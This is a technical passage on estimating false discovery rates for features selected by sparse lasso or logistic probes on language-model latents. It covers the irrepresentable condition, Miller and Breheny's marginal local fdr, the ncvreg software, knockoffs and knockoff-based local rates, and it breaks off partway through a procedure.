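When candidates are correlated, a null feature can enter the lasso before any real one. Suppose a film's rating is the sum of two uncorrelated latents, one for praise of the acting and one for praise of the plot. A third latent, for exclamation marks, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, and all three have variance 1. The third latent adds no information about the rating once the other two are known, so it is null under the fully conditional definition.

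The exclamation latent's covariance with the rating is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while each praise latent's is 1. The exclamation latent therefore enters the model first, when the penalty falls to 1.2. The praise latents enter when the penalty reaches 0.7, and the exclamation latent stays in until the penalty is zero. This happens even with unlimited data and no noise.

The irrepresentable condition states when the lasso avoids such errors. Let X_S hold the real features and let s hold the signs of their coefficients, each +1 or −1. The condition requires that every null feature xⱼ satisfies

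|xⱼᵀ X_S (X_Sᵀ X_S)⁻¹ s| < 1

The left-hand side is the sum of the coefficients from a linear regression of the null feature on the real ones, each multiplied by the sign of that real feature's effect. For the exclamation latent, the sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. With correlations of 0.4, the sum would be 0.8, and the lasso could select exactly the two praise latents. If one of the praise latents lowered the rating, the two terms would cancel.

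A researcher can't check the condition directly, because it depends on which features are real. Cavus and colleagues found correlations above 0.7, which suggests that the condition could often fail for neurons.

Independent features can also violate the condition if enough of them are real. In Su, Bogdan and Candès's simulation, each null feature has only tiny chance correlations with the 200 real ones, but the sum has a standard deviation of about √(200/809), or 0.5. The sum should therefore exceed 1 in absolute value for about 4.4% of the 800 null features, or 35. With 200 real features selected, 35 null ones make up 15% of the list, which matches the simulation's average.

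## Local false discovery rates for a lasso probe

A lasso probe's coefficients cannot serve as z-values, because most are exactly zero and the penalty has shrunk the rest. Miller and Breheny (2019), in *Feature-specific inference for penalized regression using local false discovery rates*, instead derive z-values from the conditions that the lasso's solution must satisfy. They use these to estimate each candidate's marginal local false discovery rate (mfdr), the probability that the candidate has no direct or indirect relation to the label.

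### From the lasso's conditions to a z-value

Scale each candidate's activations so that their mean is 0 and their squares sum to n, and let r = y − Xβ̂ be the part of the label that the probe leaves unexplained. At the lasso's solution,

xⱼᵀr / n = λ × sign(β̂ⱼ) if β̂ⱼ is not zero

|xⱼᵀr / n| ≤ λ if β̂ⱼ is zero

Now add the candidate's own contribution back to the residual. This gives the partial residual rⱼ = r + xⱼβ̂ⱼ, which is the label minus the contributions of all the other candidates. Since xⱼᵀxⱼ = n,

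xⱼᵀrⱼ / n = xⱼᵀr / n + β̂ⱼ

The absolute value of this score is λ + |β̂ⱼ| for a selected candidate and at most λ for any other, so the lasso selects exactly the candidates whose absolute score exceeds λ. The score is also informative for unselected candidates, whose coefficients are all zero.

If the candidates are exactly uncorrelated and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the score follows a normal distribution with mean βⱼ and variance σ²/n. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

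zⱼ = (xⱼᵀrⱼ / n) / (σ̂ / √n)

where σ̂² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n minus the number of selected candidates. A null candidate's zⱼ then follows N(0,1), and the lasso selects exactly those candidates for which |zⱼ| is above λ√n/σ̂.

Suppose n is 3,600, σ̂ is 1 and λ is 0.05, so that the cutoff is 3. A latent with a coefficient of 0.02 has a score of 0.07 and a z-value of 4.2. Dividing the coefficient itself by σ̂/√n would give only 1.2, because the penalty has removed most of the effect.

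The rest is the ordinary local fdr calculation. The null density f₀ is N(0,1), and the researcher estimates f from the z-values of all the candidates, selected or not. Miller and Breheny use either ashr or a smoothed histogram with π₀ set to 1.

If λ is so large that the lasso selects nothing, every partial residual is y, and the mfdr equals the local fdr from testing candidates one at a time. As λ falls and real features enter, the fit removes their effects from the residual, so there is less noise when testing the other candidates. Shrinkage leaves part of those effects in the residual, but that part also raises σ̂, so the z-values account for it.

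### The logistic version

Most probes predict a yes/no label with logistic regression. Let p̂ᵢ be the probe's predicted probability that text i is positive. Each text gets a weight wᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), which is largest, at 1/4, when the probe is undecided. Two sums take the place of the quantities above:

uⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)

vⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ²

The z-value is

zⱼ = (uⱼ + vⱼβ̂ⱼ) / √vⱼ

As *Marginal false discovery rate control for likelihood-based penalized regression models* shows, the L1 penalty selects a candidate exactly when |uⱼ + vⱼβ̂ⱼ|/n is above λ. This holds for any data. The claim that a null candidate's zⱼ follows N(0,1) is an approximation, and the proof needs three conditions:

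1. With the true coefficients, the sums uⱼ are approximately normal, as in ordinary logistic regression.
2. The candidate's weighted correlation with every other candidate shrinks to zero as n grows.
3. The errors in the estimated coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

The proof also treats the number of candidates as fixed while n grows, which poorly describes a probe with more latents than texts.

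The elastic net adds an L2 penalty to the lasso's L1 penalty. Its selection rule is the same as the lasso's, except that the weight on the L1 penalty replaces λ, so elastic net probes can use the same z-values.

### The average over the selected features

Miller and Breheny prove that, in linear regression, the average mfdr of the selected features equals the marginal false discovery rate of the whole model. This is the identity between the local fdr and the rate in a selected region, applied to the region A where |z| is above the lasso's cutoff:

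average mfdr in A = 2π₀Φ(−λ√n/σ) / Pr(z in A)

Here Φ(−c) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below −c. Setting π₀ to 1 and replacing Pr(z in A) with the observed share of selected candidates gives Breheny's estimate for the whole model:

2pΦ(−λ√n/σ̂) / (number selected)

where p is the number of candidates. With 10,000 latents and a cutoff of 3, the numerator is 27. If the probe selects 100 latents, the estimated rate is 27%.

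The theorem lets a researcher divide this rate among the selections. The equality is exact only when π₀, σ and f are known. Miller and Breheny find that the two figures are usually close when estimates are used instead.

### Why correlation usually makes the estimates too high

When candidates are correlated, the score has a third part:

xⱼᵀrⱼ / n = βⱼ + xⱼᵀε / n + xⱼᵀX₋ⱼ(β₋ⱼ − β̂₋ⱼ) / n

Here ε is the noise, and the subscript −j means "all candidates except j". The first two terms produce the normal distribution above. The third adds errors in the other candidates' coefficients to candidate j's score, in proportion to j's correlation with those candidates, so it is zero if j is uncorrelated with them.

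Breheny uses two null candidates to explain why correlation usually reduces false selections. Suppose λ is 0.05 and two null latents have chance covariances of 0.07 and 0.06 with the label. If they are uncorrelated, the lasso selects both. If their correlation is 0.8, the lasso selects the stronger one with a coefficient of 0.02, which lowers the other's score to 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.044, below λ, so the lasso does not select it. When the two chance covariances have opposite signs, correlation can instead cause the lasso to select a candidate it would otherwise have left out. But positively correlated candidates seldom have chance covariances of opposite signs, so the first effect dominates. The null scores have thinner tails than N(0,1), so an estimate based on N(0,1) overstates the number of false selections.

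The size of the error depends on how the features are correlated. Breheny simulated 100 observations with six causal features and 494 noise features. When the correlation between noise features was 0.8 for neighbours and fell with distance, the estimated rate was 20% at a penalty where the true rate was 14%. When every pair of noise features had a correlation of 0.8, the estimate at the same penalty was 23% and the true rate was 1%.

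Shuffling can correct this for the model as a whole. Breheny refitted the lasso to shuffled outcomes and counted how many features it selected, which lowered the estimate from 23% to 4%. Shuffling the residuals instead was more accurate. At a smaller penalty, where the true rate was 8%, shuffled residuals gave 8%, shuffled outcomes gave 16%, and the formula gave 90%. Both methods require many more lasso fits, and neither gives a rate for each feature.

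### How accurate the estimates are

Miller and Breheny first simulated 1,000 observations of 600 independent features, 60 of them real. The mfdrs were almost perfectly calibrated. They then broke the assumptions with 200 observations of 600 correlated features:

- Six causal features affected the outcome.
- Another 54 features had no effect of their own, but each had a correlation of 0.5 with a causal feature.
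- The other 540 were noise, with correlations of 0.8 between neighbours that faded with distance.

Only the 540 noise features counted as false. Miller and Breheny compared two common choices of penalty. The cross-validated penalty gives the lowest prediction error on held-out parts of the data. The one-standard-error penalty is the largest whose error is within one standard error of that minimum, so it selects fewer features.

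The table shows the share of noise among features whose estimated rate fell in each range. If the estimates were calibrated, each share would lie within the range at the top of its column.

| Outcome and method | Up to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one feature at a time | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear, mfdr, one-standard-error penalty | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
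| Linear, mfdr, cross-validated penalty | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Logistic, one feature at a time | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Logistic, mfdr, one-standard-error penalty | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Logistic, mfdr, cross-validated penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

At the cross-validated penalty, the mfdr was either calibrated or too high. It was too low only for estimates between 0.6 and 0.8 at the one-standard-error penalty in linear regression, where 84% of the features were noise. Testing one feature at a time gave estimates that were too low in five of the ten ranges. The underestimates occurred at estimates above 0.2, where few researchers would report a feature as a discovery.

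In logistic regression, the mfdr was much too high in the middle ranges. Of the features with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6, at most 15% were noise. A researcher who kept only features with estimates below 0.2 would report almost no noise features, but would discard many features related to the outcome.

One likely reason is how the logistic version measures noise. In linear regression, σ̂ comes from the actual residuals. In logistic regression, the weights come from the predicted probabilities, which the penalty pulls towards the middle. Suppose a probe classifies every text correctly but, because of shrinkage, gives each correct answer a probability of only 0.9. Every residual then has size 0.1, but the weights imply a typical size of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. Null z-values therefore have a standard deviation of about 1/3 instead of 1.

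### Comparison with other methods

Fitting candidates jointly can also find more real features. In the simulation with independent features, a real feature's z-value averages about 2.9 when tested alone, because the other 59 real features add to the noise. It would average 4 if the model removed all their effects. With a cutoff of 0.1, the mfdr at the cross-validated penalty found 61% more real features than one-at-a-time testing. In the correlated simulation, the mfdr found only 5% more, but one-at-a-time testing selected 36 times as many features that were merely correlated with a causal one.

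Miller and Breheny also compared the mfdr, with the same cutoff of 0.1, with methods that aim for an FDR of 10% under stricter definitions. These are the average numbers of features selected in the correlated simulation:

| Method | Definition of a false feature | Causal (of 6) | Correlated (of 54) | Noise (of 540) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mfdr below 0.1 | marginal | 3.84 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Repeated sample splitting | fully conditional | 2.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
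| Knockoffs | fully conditional | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Four tests along the lasso path | pathwise | 0.84–1.45 | 0.06–0.10 | 0 |

The mfdr found nearly twice as many causal features as sample splitting and nine times as many as knockoffs, but it uses a looser definition of a false discovery. It counts only noise features, while the other two methods also count features that are merely correlated. Only 3% of the mfdr's selections were noise, but about 16% were noise or merely correlated, which is above the 10% limit that the stricter methods are designed to meet. Knockoffs were also at a disadvantage because only six features were causal, and with a 10% target their usual version selects either at least ten features or none.

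### Genes that predict BRCA1

Miller and Breheny applied the method to data from 536 breast cancer patients, searching 17,813 genes for those whose activity predicts that of BRCA1, a gene that suppresses tumours. Testing the genes one at a time gave 8,431 of them a local fdr below 0.1. The lasso with the cross-validated penalty selected 96 genes.

The average mfdr of the 96 genes was 0.76, so about 73 of them should be false. Breheny's own analysis of these data, using his formula, gave a similar rate of 77%. But 16 of the 96 genes had an mfdr below 0.1, so a researcher can keep the most accurate model and still say which of its genes to trust. The alternative is a larger penalty, such as the one-standard-error penalty, which selected 49 genes with an average mfdr of 0.026, or about one false gene, but had an 11% higher prediction error.

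The estimate of 73 is hard to accept if "false" means unrelated to BRCA1. If most of the 8,431 genes from the one-at-a-time analysis are truly associated with BRCA1, then nearly half of all the candidates are, and even 96 genes picked at random would include only about 50 false ones.

Individual genes show the same contradiction. The gene C17orf53 has a local fdr below 0.0001 when tested alone, an mfdr of 0.0005 at the one-standard-error penalty, and an mfdr of 0.32 at the cross-validated penalty. The penalty changes the partial residual but not whether the gene is associated with BRCA1. The residual changes because other genes in the larger model already explain what C17orf53 could have explained.

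Miller and Breheny derive the mfdr for marginal false discoveries, but they acknowledge that the model adjusts for other features. A high mfdr can therefore mean that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, or that it adds little to the other features in the model. A low mfdr is easier to interpret because it is evidence of an association that the rest of the model does not explain.

A study of lung cancer among smokers is closer to a probe, since its outcome is yes or no. *Marginal false discovery rate control for likelihood-based penalized regression models* reports that, with 192 smokers and 22,215 genes, the cross-validated lasso selected 71 genes and misclassified 24.5% of the smokers. The estimated false discovery rate was 100%, because a lasso with that penalty could easily select 71 genes even if none were related to cancer. Raising the penalty lowered the estimate to 7.8%, but it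 left ten genes and increased the misclassification rate to 30.7%.

Part of the conflict between accuracy and reliability comes from shrinkage. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) shrinks large coefficients less than the lasso does. In Breheny's analysis of the BRCA1 data, MCP selected 38 genes with an estimated rate of 5% and explained 58% of the variation in BRCA1 activity. The lasso used 96 genes to explain 61%, and explained 57% when Breheny raised its penalty to reach the same rate.

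### Using the coefficients after all

Hidmi and Weinstein (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework*, show that the nonzero coefficients can give local fdrs directly when the features are independent and normal and the numbers of observations and features are both large. Each lasso coefficient then behaves like the true coefficient plus normal noise with standard deviation τ, moved towards zero by a fixed amount and stopping at zero. This noise includes the errors in all the other coefficients.

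Null coefficients that remain nonzero after this shrinkage have a known distribution, the tail of a normal curve. Its two unknowns, τ and the amount of shrinkage, can be estimated from the fitted model. The local fdr at a coefficient of size b is the usual ratio of the null density to the density of all coefficients. In simulations with 14,000 observations and 14,000 features, 10% of them real, the predicted rates closely matched the actual share of null features among those with similar coefficients.

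This approach is close to Miller and Breheny's. To recover the unshrunken effect, Miller and Breheny add λ to the size of the coefficient, while Hidmi and Weinstein add λ/(1 − s/n), where s is the number of selected features and n is the number of texts. With 4,000 texts, the two amounts differ by 2.6% if the probe selects 100 latents and by a third if it selects 1,000.

Hidmi and Weinstein also prove that the best penalty for ranking features by local fdr is the one that minimises the error in the estimated coefficients. Cross-validation comes close to finding it. This supports using the most accurate model and then dropping its doubtful features, instead of raising the penalty until few features remain. But the proof does not cover correlated features, and SAE latents are far from normally distributed because they are zero on most texts.

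### The ncvreg software

Breheny's R package ncvreg has reported a table of mfdrs for fitted models since April 2018. It covers linear, logistic, Poisson and survival models. The current version, from November 2025, also gives intervals for the coefficients. Harris and Breheny (2025) developed intervals of this kind in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*. These are designed to contain the true values at the stated rate on average over all features, though not for each feature separately.

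The default penalty in ncvreg is MCP, so a lasso probe requires setting the penalty explicitly. The package's guide, *Local False Discovery Rates*, describes a smoothed histogram with π₀ set to 1, but the code in *R/local-mfdr.R* uses ashr whenever ashr is installed.

When nearly all features are null, ashr may estimate that all of them are and return mfdrs near 1 for every feature. This happened in Miller and Breheny's study of lung cancer survival, where the histogram method still gave one gene an mfdr of 0.07. When the null z-values vary less than N(0,1), the histogram method can wrongly assign a lower mfdr to a feature at z = 0 than to one somewhat further from 0.

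For logistic models, the code also stores the weights in an n × n matrix. With 100,000 texts, the matrix would take about 80 gigabytes. The sum Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ² gives the same vⱼ without the matrix and takes one line of code in any language used to train probes.

### Applying the method to a probe

Miller and Breheny tested the mfdr on simulated data and gene activity, not on the activations of neural networks. The procedure below is an extrapolation from the conditions of their method:

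1. Average each latent's activations over each document, and scale each latent to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Fit an L1-penalised logistic regression to all the candidates, choosing λ by cross-validation.
3. Calculate uⱼ, vⱼ and zⱼ for every candidate, including those with a coefficient of zero.
4. Plot the z-values and check whether their centre resembles N(0,1).
5. Estimate f and calculate the mfdrs.

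The formula for zⱼ and the selection rule carry over exactly, because they follow from the L1 penalty itself, but the N(0,1) null is a less safe assumption. Successful probes classify most texts correctly, so shrinkage would make the distribution of their null z-values narrower than N(0,1), as in the example above, and nearly every latent could get a high mfdr. Two possible corrections are to fit an empirical null to the central z-values, or to replace √vⱼ with the square root of Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², which measures noise from the actual residuals. Either would need testing on data where the real features are known.

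### Probes that filter or rank candidates first

Many probes, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, apply the L1 penalty only to a shortlist of latents with large mean differences. Treating the shortlist as the whole set of candidates would make the mfdrs far too low, because it ignores the search that produced the list.

A researcher can still filter first to save time, provided they check the result. After fitting the probe, they calculate |uⱼ|/n for every discarded latent. If none exceeds λ, the probe is also the lasso's solution for the full set, because any coefficients that meet the lasso's conditions are a solution. If some exceed λ, the researcher should add those latents back and refit.

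A probe that takes the top k latents by mean difference has no λ, and its selections are not the latents with the largest zⱼ, so the theorem about the average mfdr does not apply to the selected set. The ordinary local fdr, which comes from testing each latent alone, fits this kind of probe better.

*Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2024) gives an estimate of the false discovery rate (FDR) of the whole list that works with any selection rule. For each candidate, the method calculates how often the rule would select it if it were null, holding fixed the information in the data about the other candidates. It divides each such selection by the length of the list and adds up the results over candidates. To avoid counting strong features, it sets a candidate's contribution to zero if its p-value is 0.1 or less, and divides the other contributions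 by 0.9 to compensate. On average, the estimate is at least as large as the true FDR.

The method's null is fully conditional, so a near-duplicate of a real feature counts as a false discovery. In one simulation with 600 observations and 200 features, 20 of them real, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.8, and every lasso model that predicted well had an FDR above 40%. The method needs either more observations than candidates or a known distribution for the candidates. Meeting the first condition is feasible for a layer of 768 neurons, but a dictionary of a million latents would require over a million observations.

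### Near-duplicate latents

An L1 probe on SAE latents would often choose among interchangeable candidates. Because the mfdr uses the marginal definition, near-duplicates that the probe selects together count as separate true discoveries.

More often the lasso would select one near-duplicate and leave the others out. Under the lasso's conditions, a selected latent's covariance with the residual is exactly λ in size. If another latent has a correlation ρ with it and is otherwise unrelated to the residual, its covariance is about ρλ. With a cutoff of 3 and a correlation of 0.95, the unselected latent has a z-value of about 2.85, so a new sample of texts could easily reverse the choice.

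These near misses can also distort the mfdrs of unrelated latents. Among 9,500 null latents with z-values from N(0,1), about 11 fall between 2.8 and 3. If 50 near-duplicates that the probe rejected as redundant with selected latents fall there too, the local fdr in that interval is at most 11/61, or 18%. A smooth estimate of f would also lower the estimated local fdr just above the cutoff, though by less, so a null latent selected at z = 3.1 would look more reliable than it is.

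Grouping similar latents is a partial solution. Miller's *Marginal false discovery rate approaches to inference on penalized regression models* extends the method to the group lasso, which selects or drops whole groups of features. A researcher could cluster latents by the correlation of their activations, without using the labels, and then estimate an mfdr for each cluster. This would count ten near-duplicates as one discovery, but the result would depend on how similar two latents must be to share a cluster.

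### Reporting more than one penalty

The mfdr depends on λ, so an mfdr reported without λ is hard to interpret. Probing studies often use Python's scikit-learn library, which sets the penalty through a parameter C, with λ = 1/(nC) for n texts. Two probes with the same C but different numbers of texts therefore have different penalties.

The dependence can also be informative if a researcher reports each latent's local fdr when tested alone next to its mfdr at the cross-validated penalty. If both are high, the latent is probably unrelated to the label, or too weakly related to detect. If only the mfdr is high, as with the gene C17orf53, the latent is associated with the label but adds little to the other latents in the probe. If both are low, the latent carries information that the rest of the probe lacks, though it may reflect a quirk of the texts, such as a final full stop.

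## Knockoffs and local rates for correlated candidates

The mfdr counts a near-duplicate of a real latent as a true discovery. Testing whether a latent adds anything to the others requires the fully conditional definition, but valid p-values for it are hard to obtain. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features and recorded the p-value of one null feature. It fell below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3% of the simulations, instead of the expected 0.1%. With more candidates than observations, ordinary logistic regression gives no p-values.

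Knockoffs don't require p-values. For each latent, the researcher creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label beyond what the original latents provide. The researcher then fits one probe to the originals and copies together, and a null latent should do no better than its copy.

### How to build the copies

Shuffling a latent's activations among the texts would not give a suitable copy. In the film-review example, the title latent correlates with the praise latent but adds no information beyond it. A penalised probe leaves part of the praise latent's effect in the residual, and the title latent can account for some of that effect. Shuffling destroys the correlation that makes this possible, so the title latent would appear more important than its copy despite being null.

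Knockoffs are valid if the researcher creates them without using the labels and they have the exchange property. This property means that swapping any set of candidates with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all candidates and knockoffs unchanged.

If the candidates follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the copies are easy to construct. The researcher chooses a diagonal matrix D and, for each text with activations x, draws the copies from a normal distribution with

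mean x − DΣ⁻¹x and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D

The copies then have the same covariances with each other, and with the other originals, as the originals have among themselves. Only the covariance between a candidate and its own copy differs, and it equals the candidate's variance minus its entry in D.

Suppose the praise and title latents have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and both entries of D are 0.8. The correlations are then:

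| | Praise | Title | Praise copy | Title copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Title | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Praise copy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Title copy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Swapping the title latent with its copy exchanges the second and fourth rows and the second and fourth columns, which leaves the table unchanged. A joint normal distribution depends only on its means and covariances, so the swap leaves the distribution unchanged too.

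Larger entries in D are better because they make the copies less similar to the originals. But the covariances in the table are only possible if 2Σ − D has no negative eigenvalues. If all the entries of D are equal, they can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, so the limit here is 0.8. If the two latents had a correlation of 0.95, the limit would be 0.1, and each latent would have a correlation of 0.9 with its own copy.

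Such close copies reduce power. In a regression on one latent and its copy, the z-value for the difference between their coefficients is about √(D/2) times the z-value the latent would have alone. If the latent would have a z-value of 10 alone, the z-value for the difference would be about 7.1 with D = 1 and 2.2 with D = 0.1.

### Why a null latent outscores its copy half the time

Let bⱼ be candidate j's coefficient in a lasso fitted to the originals and copies together, and let b̃ⱼ be its copy's coefficient. The knockoff statistic is

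Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

A large positive W is evidence that the candidate is real. Cross-validation can set the penalty, and other measures of importance, such as those from a random forest, can replace the coefficients. The only requirement is that swapping a candidate with its copy reverses the sign of its W and changes nothing else.

If candidate j is null, Wⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative. The proof has three steps:

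1. By the exchange property, swapping candidate j with its copy does not change the joint distribution of the candidates and copies.
2. Given all the candidates and copies, the label depends only on the candidates other than j, because j is null and the copies contain no extra information about the label. The swap therefore does not change the joint distribution with the label either.
3. The data with the two columns swapped are thus exactly as likely as the actual data, and they give −Wⱼ instead of Wⱼ.

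The same argument applies to swapping any group of null candidates at once. So, given the sizes of all the W's, the signs of the null W's are independent fair coin flips, however strongly the candidates are correlated. Correlation can make the null histogram of z-values much wider in one study than in another, but with knockoffs the negative half of the histogram of W's shows how wide the null part of the positive half is.

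### The knockoff+ threshold

For any t above zero, about as many null candidates have a W of −t or less as have a W of t or more. The number of candidates at −t or below is therefore an estimate of the number of false selections at cutoff t. It tends to be too high, because some real candidates also have negative W's. The knockoff+ procedure uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

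and selects every candidate with a W of at least t. For example, if 60 candidates are at or above t and four are at or below −t, the ratio is 5/60, or 8.3%, which meets a target of 10%.

The 1 in the numerator matters when lists are short. Suppose every candidate is null. The largest W in absolute size is positive half the time, and whenever it is, the procedure without the 1 would select at least that candidate. At least half of such studies would therefore return an entirely false list. With the 1, a target of 10% requires at least ten selections.

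Candès and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the FDR at or below q for any number of texts and candidates, and for any relation between the candidates and the label.

### What the guarantee requires

Instead of assuming a model for the label, the researcher must know the joint distribution of the candidates. Candès and colleagues argue that this is often preferable because unlabelled data can be plentiful. It is plentiful for language models, since a researcher can collect activations from any amount of unlabelled text. But estimating a joint distribution of thousands of latents is still difficult.

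Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, calculate the cost of getting it wrong. Let Pⱼ be the true distribution of candidate j given the others, and let Qⱼ be the estimate that the researcher uses to build the copies. For text i, let xᵢⱼ be the candidate's value and x̃ᵢⱼ its copy's value. The error for candidate j is

Eⱼ = Σᵢ log [ Pⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Qⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ) / ( Qⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Pⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ) ) ]

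It measures how strongly the data reveal which column is the original and which is the copy. For any ε of zero or more, the FDR is at most

q × e^ε + Pr(some null candidate has Eⱼ above ε)

With a target FDR of 10% and an ε of 0.2, the bound is about 12% plus the second term. Because Eⱼ is a sum over texts, a fixed inaccuracy in Qⱼ loosens the bound more as the number of labelled texts grows.

The result assumes that Pⱼ and Qⱼ allow the same values. SAE latents break this assumption if their copies are drawn from a normal distribution, because a latent is exactly zero on many texts and its copy never is. The zeros would show which one is the original, and the bound would give no guarantee.

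The bound describes the worst case, and the actual FDR can be much lower. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove that for some statistics that use only means and covariances, copies with the right means and covariances are enough to control the FDR in large samples, even if the candidates are not normally distributed. They tested this on HIV mutation data, where each candidate is either present or absent. With normally distributed copies and a target of 20%, the FDR was near the target in almost all cases.

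This result does not cover the usual sparse probe. A lasso with squared error uses only the covariances of the candidates and the label, but a logistic regression also depends on other aspects of their distribution. Fan and colleagues conjecture that for such statistics the copies must match those aspects too. Barber and colleagues point to simulations in which matching means and covariances was not enough for heavy-tailed candidates, which occasionally take very large values. A latent that is usually zero and sometimes large is heavy-tailed in this sense.

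Candès and colleagues give another way to build copies, which works for any known distribution. It draws the first copy from the distribution of the first candidate given all the others, the second copy from the distribution of the second candidate given the others and the first copy, and so on. These distributions could include a lump of probability at zero, but calculating them for hundreds of latents would be hard. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) instead trains a neural network to generate copies that match more than the means and covariances.

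*Deep Knockoffs* also describes two kinds of check. The first compares the data before and after swapping candidates with their copies. For example, a researcher can mix the two versions and find each text's nearest neighbour. If the copies are good, the neighbour comes from the same version about half the time. The second keeps the real candidates but replaces the labels with simulated ones that depend on a known set of candidates. The researcher then runs the procedure many times and counts the false selections. This check is more direct, because even poor copies sometimes keep the FDR under control. However, its result depends on how the researcher simulates the labels.

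### From a list to a rate for each candidate

Like Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, knockoff+ controls an average over the list. To get a local fdr for each candidate under the fully conditional definition, a researcher could use the conditional randomization test. For each candidate, this test builds a null distribution by repeatedly redrawing the candidate from its distribution given the others and refitting the probe. The researcher could then use the resulting p-values in an ordinary local fdr calculation. But the number of refits grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates, which Candès and colleagues consider prohibitive for hundreds of thousands of candidates.

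A single set of knockoff statistics is enough for the method that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2026, which estimates the ratio f(−w)/f(w). It applies the two-groups model to the W's and assumes only that the null density f₀ is symmetric around zero. For any w above zero,

fdr(w) = π₀f₀(w) / f(w) = π₀f₀(−w) / f(w) ≤ f(−w) / f(w)

The second equality uses the symmetry, and the inequality holds because f(−w) also includes real candidates with negative W's.

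The bound is close to the true local fdr if real candidates seldom have large negative W's. Suppose 90% of the W's come from N(0,1) and the rest from N(2.5,1). The bound and the true local fdr are then both 58% at w = 2 and both 10% at w = 3. The gap is larger if the distributions have heavy tails. It could also be large for near-duplicate latents, because a real latent that closely resembles its knockoff copy will often score below it. The bound would then overstate the local fdr, which is safer than understating it.

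The average of f(−w)/f(w) over the candidates at or above a cutoff t is the share of W's at or below −t divided by the share at or above t. This ratio is the knockoff estimate of the whole list's FDR, without the 1 added to the numerator. The local rates therefore average to the list's estimated FDR, as with the mfdr for a lasso.

Another advantage of the ratio over the mfdr is that it doesn't depend on the width or shape of the null distribution, provided the distribution is symmetric. The mfdr of a logistic probe assumes that null z-values follow N(0,1), which shrinkage makes doubtful.

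### Estimating the ratio by logistic regression

Suppose 40 candidates have a W close to 0.5 in absolute size, and eight of the 40 are negative. The estimated ratio there is 8/32, or 25%. Such counts are noisy, so Xiang and colleagues smooth them. Among candidates whose W has absolute size w, the odds of a negative sign are exactly f(−w)/f(w), and logistic regression is a standard method for estimating odds. Their procedure has five steps:

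1. Remove candidates with a W of exactly zero, which are common with the lasso.
2. Make a rough estimate of the ratio that can only fall as the absolute size of W grows.
3. Find the sizes at which this estimate first drops below 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts whether W is negative from a smooth curve in its absolute size. The curve can bend at the sizes from step 3. It is flat near zero and straight beyond the largest sizes.
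5. Convert the predicted probability p of a negative sign to the ratio p/(1 − p).

A researcher can then select the candidates above the first point where the estimated ratio falls to a chosen level α. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under weak dependence and some smoothness conditions, the share of null candidates among those just above the cutoff is at most α plus an error that vanishes as the number of candidates grows.

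The method also works for other statistics with a symmetric null. Xiang and colleagues reanalyse an experiment that tested 14,747 protein sites for binding to a chemical compound. Researchers in that field usually select sites where the compound reduces a signal to a quarter or less. The estimated ratio at that cutoff is 51%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 56%, so a site that only just qualifies could easily be a false discovery.

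Mirror statistics have the same symmetry under the null as knockoff statistics but do not require a synthetic copy of the candidates. A researcher who cannot model the distribution of SAE latents might therefore prefer them, although they require their own assumptions about how the label depends on the candidates. *Bayesian Mirror for False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) develops a new version of these statistics.

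### How accurate the local rates are

Xiang and colleagues simulated 3,000 observations of 1,000 features, 100 of them real. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0.25 and fell quickly with distance. Each real feature had a coefficient of 4.5/√3000, or about 0.08. For W, they used the largest penalty at which either the feature or its copy entered the lasso, with a positive sign if the feature entered first and a negative one if the copy did.

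Repeating the simulation 1,000 times gave the true ratio and the true local fdr at each value of W. The estimate from a single run was slightly too high but followed the shape of the true curve.

This is a favourable test because the correlations are mild compared with those between near-duplicate latents, and because the simulation uses the original 2015 version of knockoffs. That version builds copies from the observed data, so it does not require the distribution of the features. However, it is valid only for linear regression with normal noise and at least as many observations as features, so it would not suit a probe with yes/no labels.

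The usual standard errors for the estimated ratio were much too small. They assume that the W's are independent, but only the signs of the null W's are independent. Over part of the range of W, the 95% intervals contained the true ratio much less than 95% of the time.

Resampling the observations with replacement, a common remedy for unreliable standard errors, also failed with 10,000 observations and 400 features. The resampled data produced many large negative W's that were not in the original data, and most of them belonged to real features. The method worked when there were only 40 features.

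Xiang and colleagues' solution is to simulate new outcomes from a fitted model:

1. Use the lasso to select features, and refit the selected ones by least squares.
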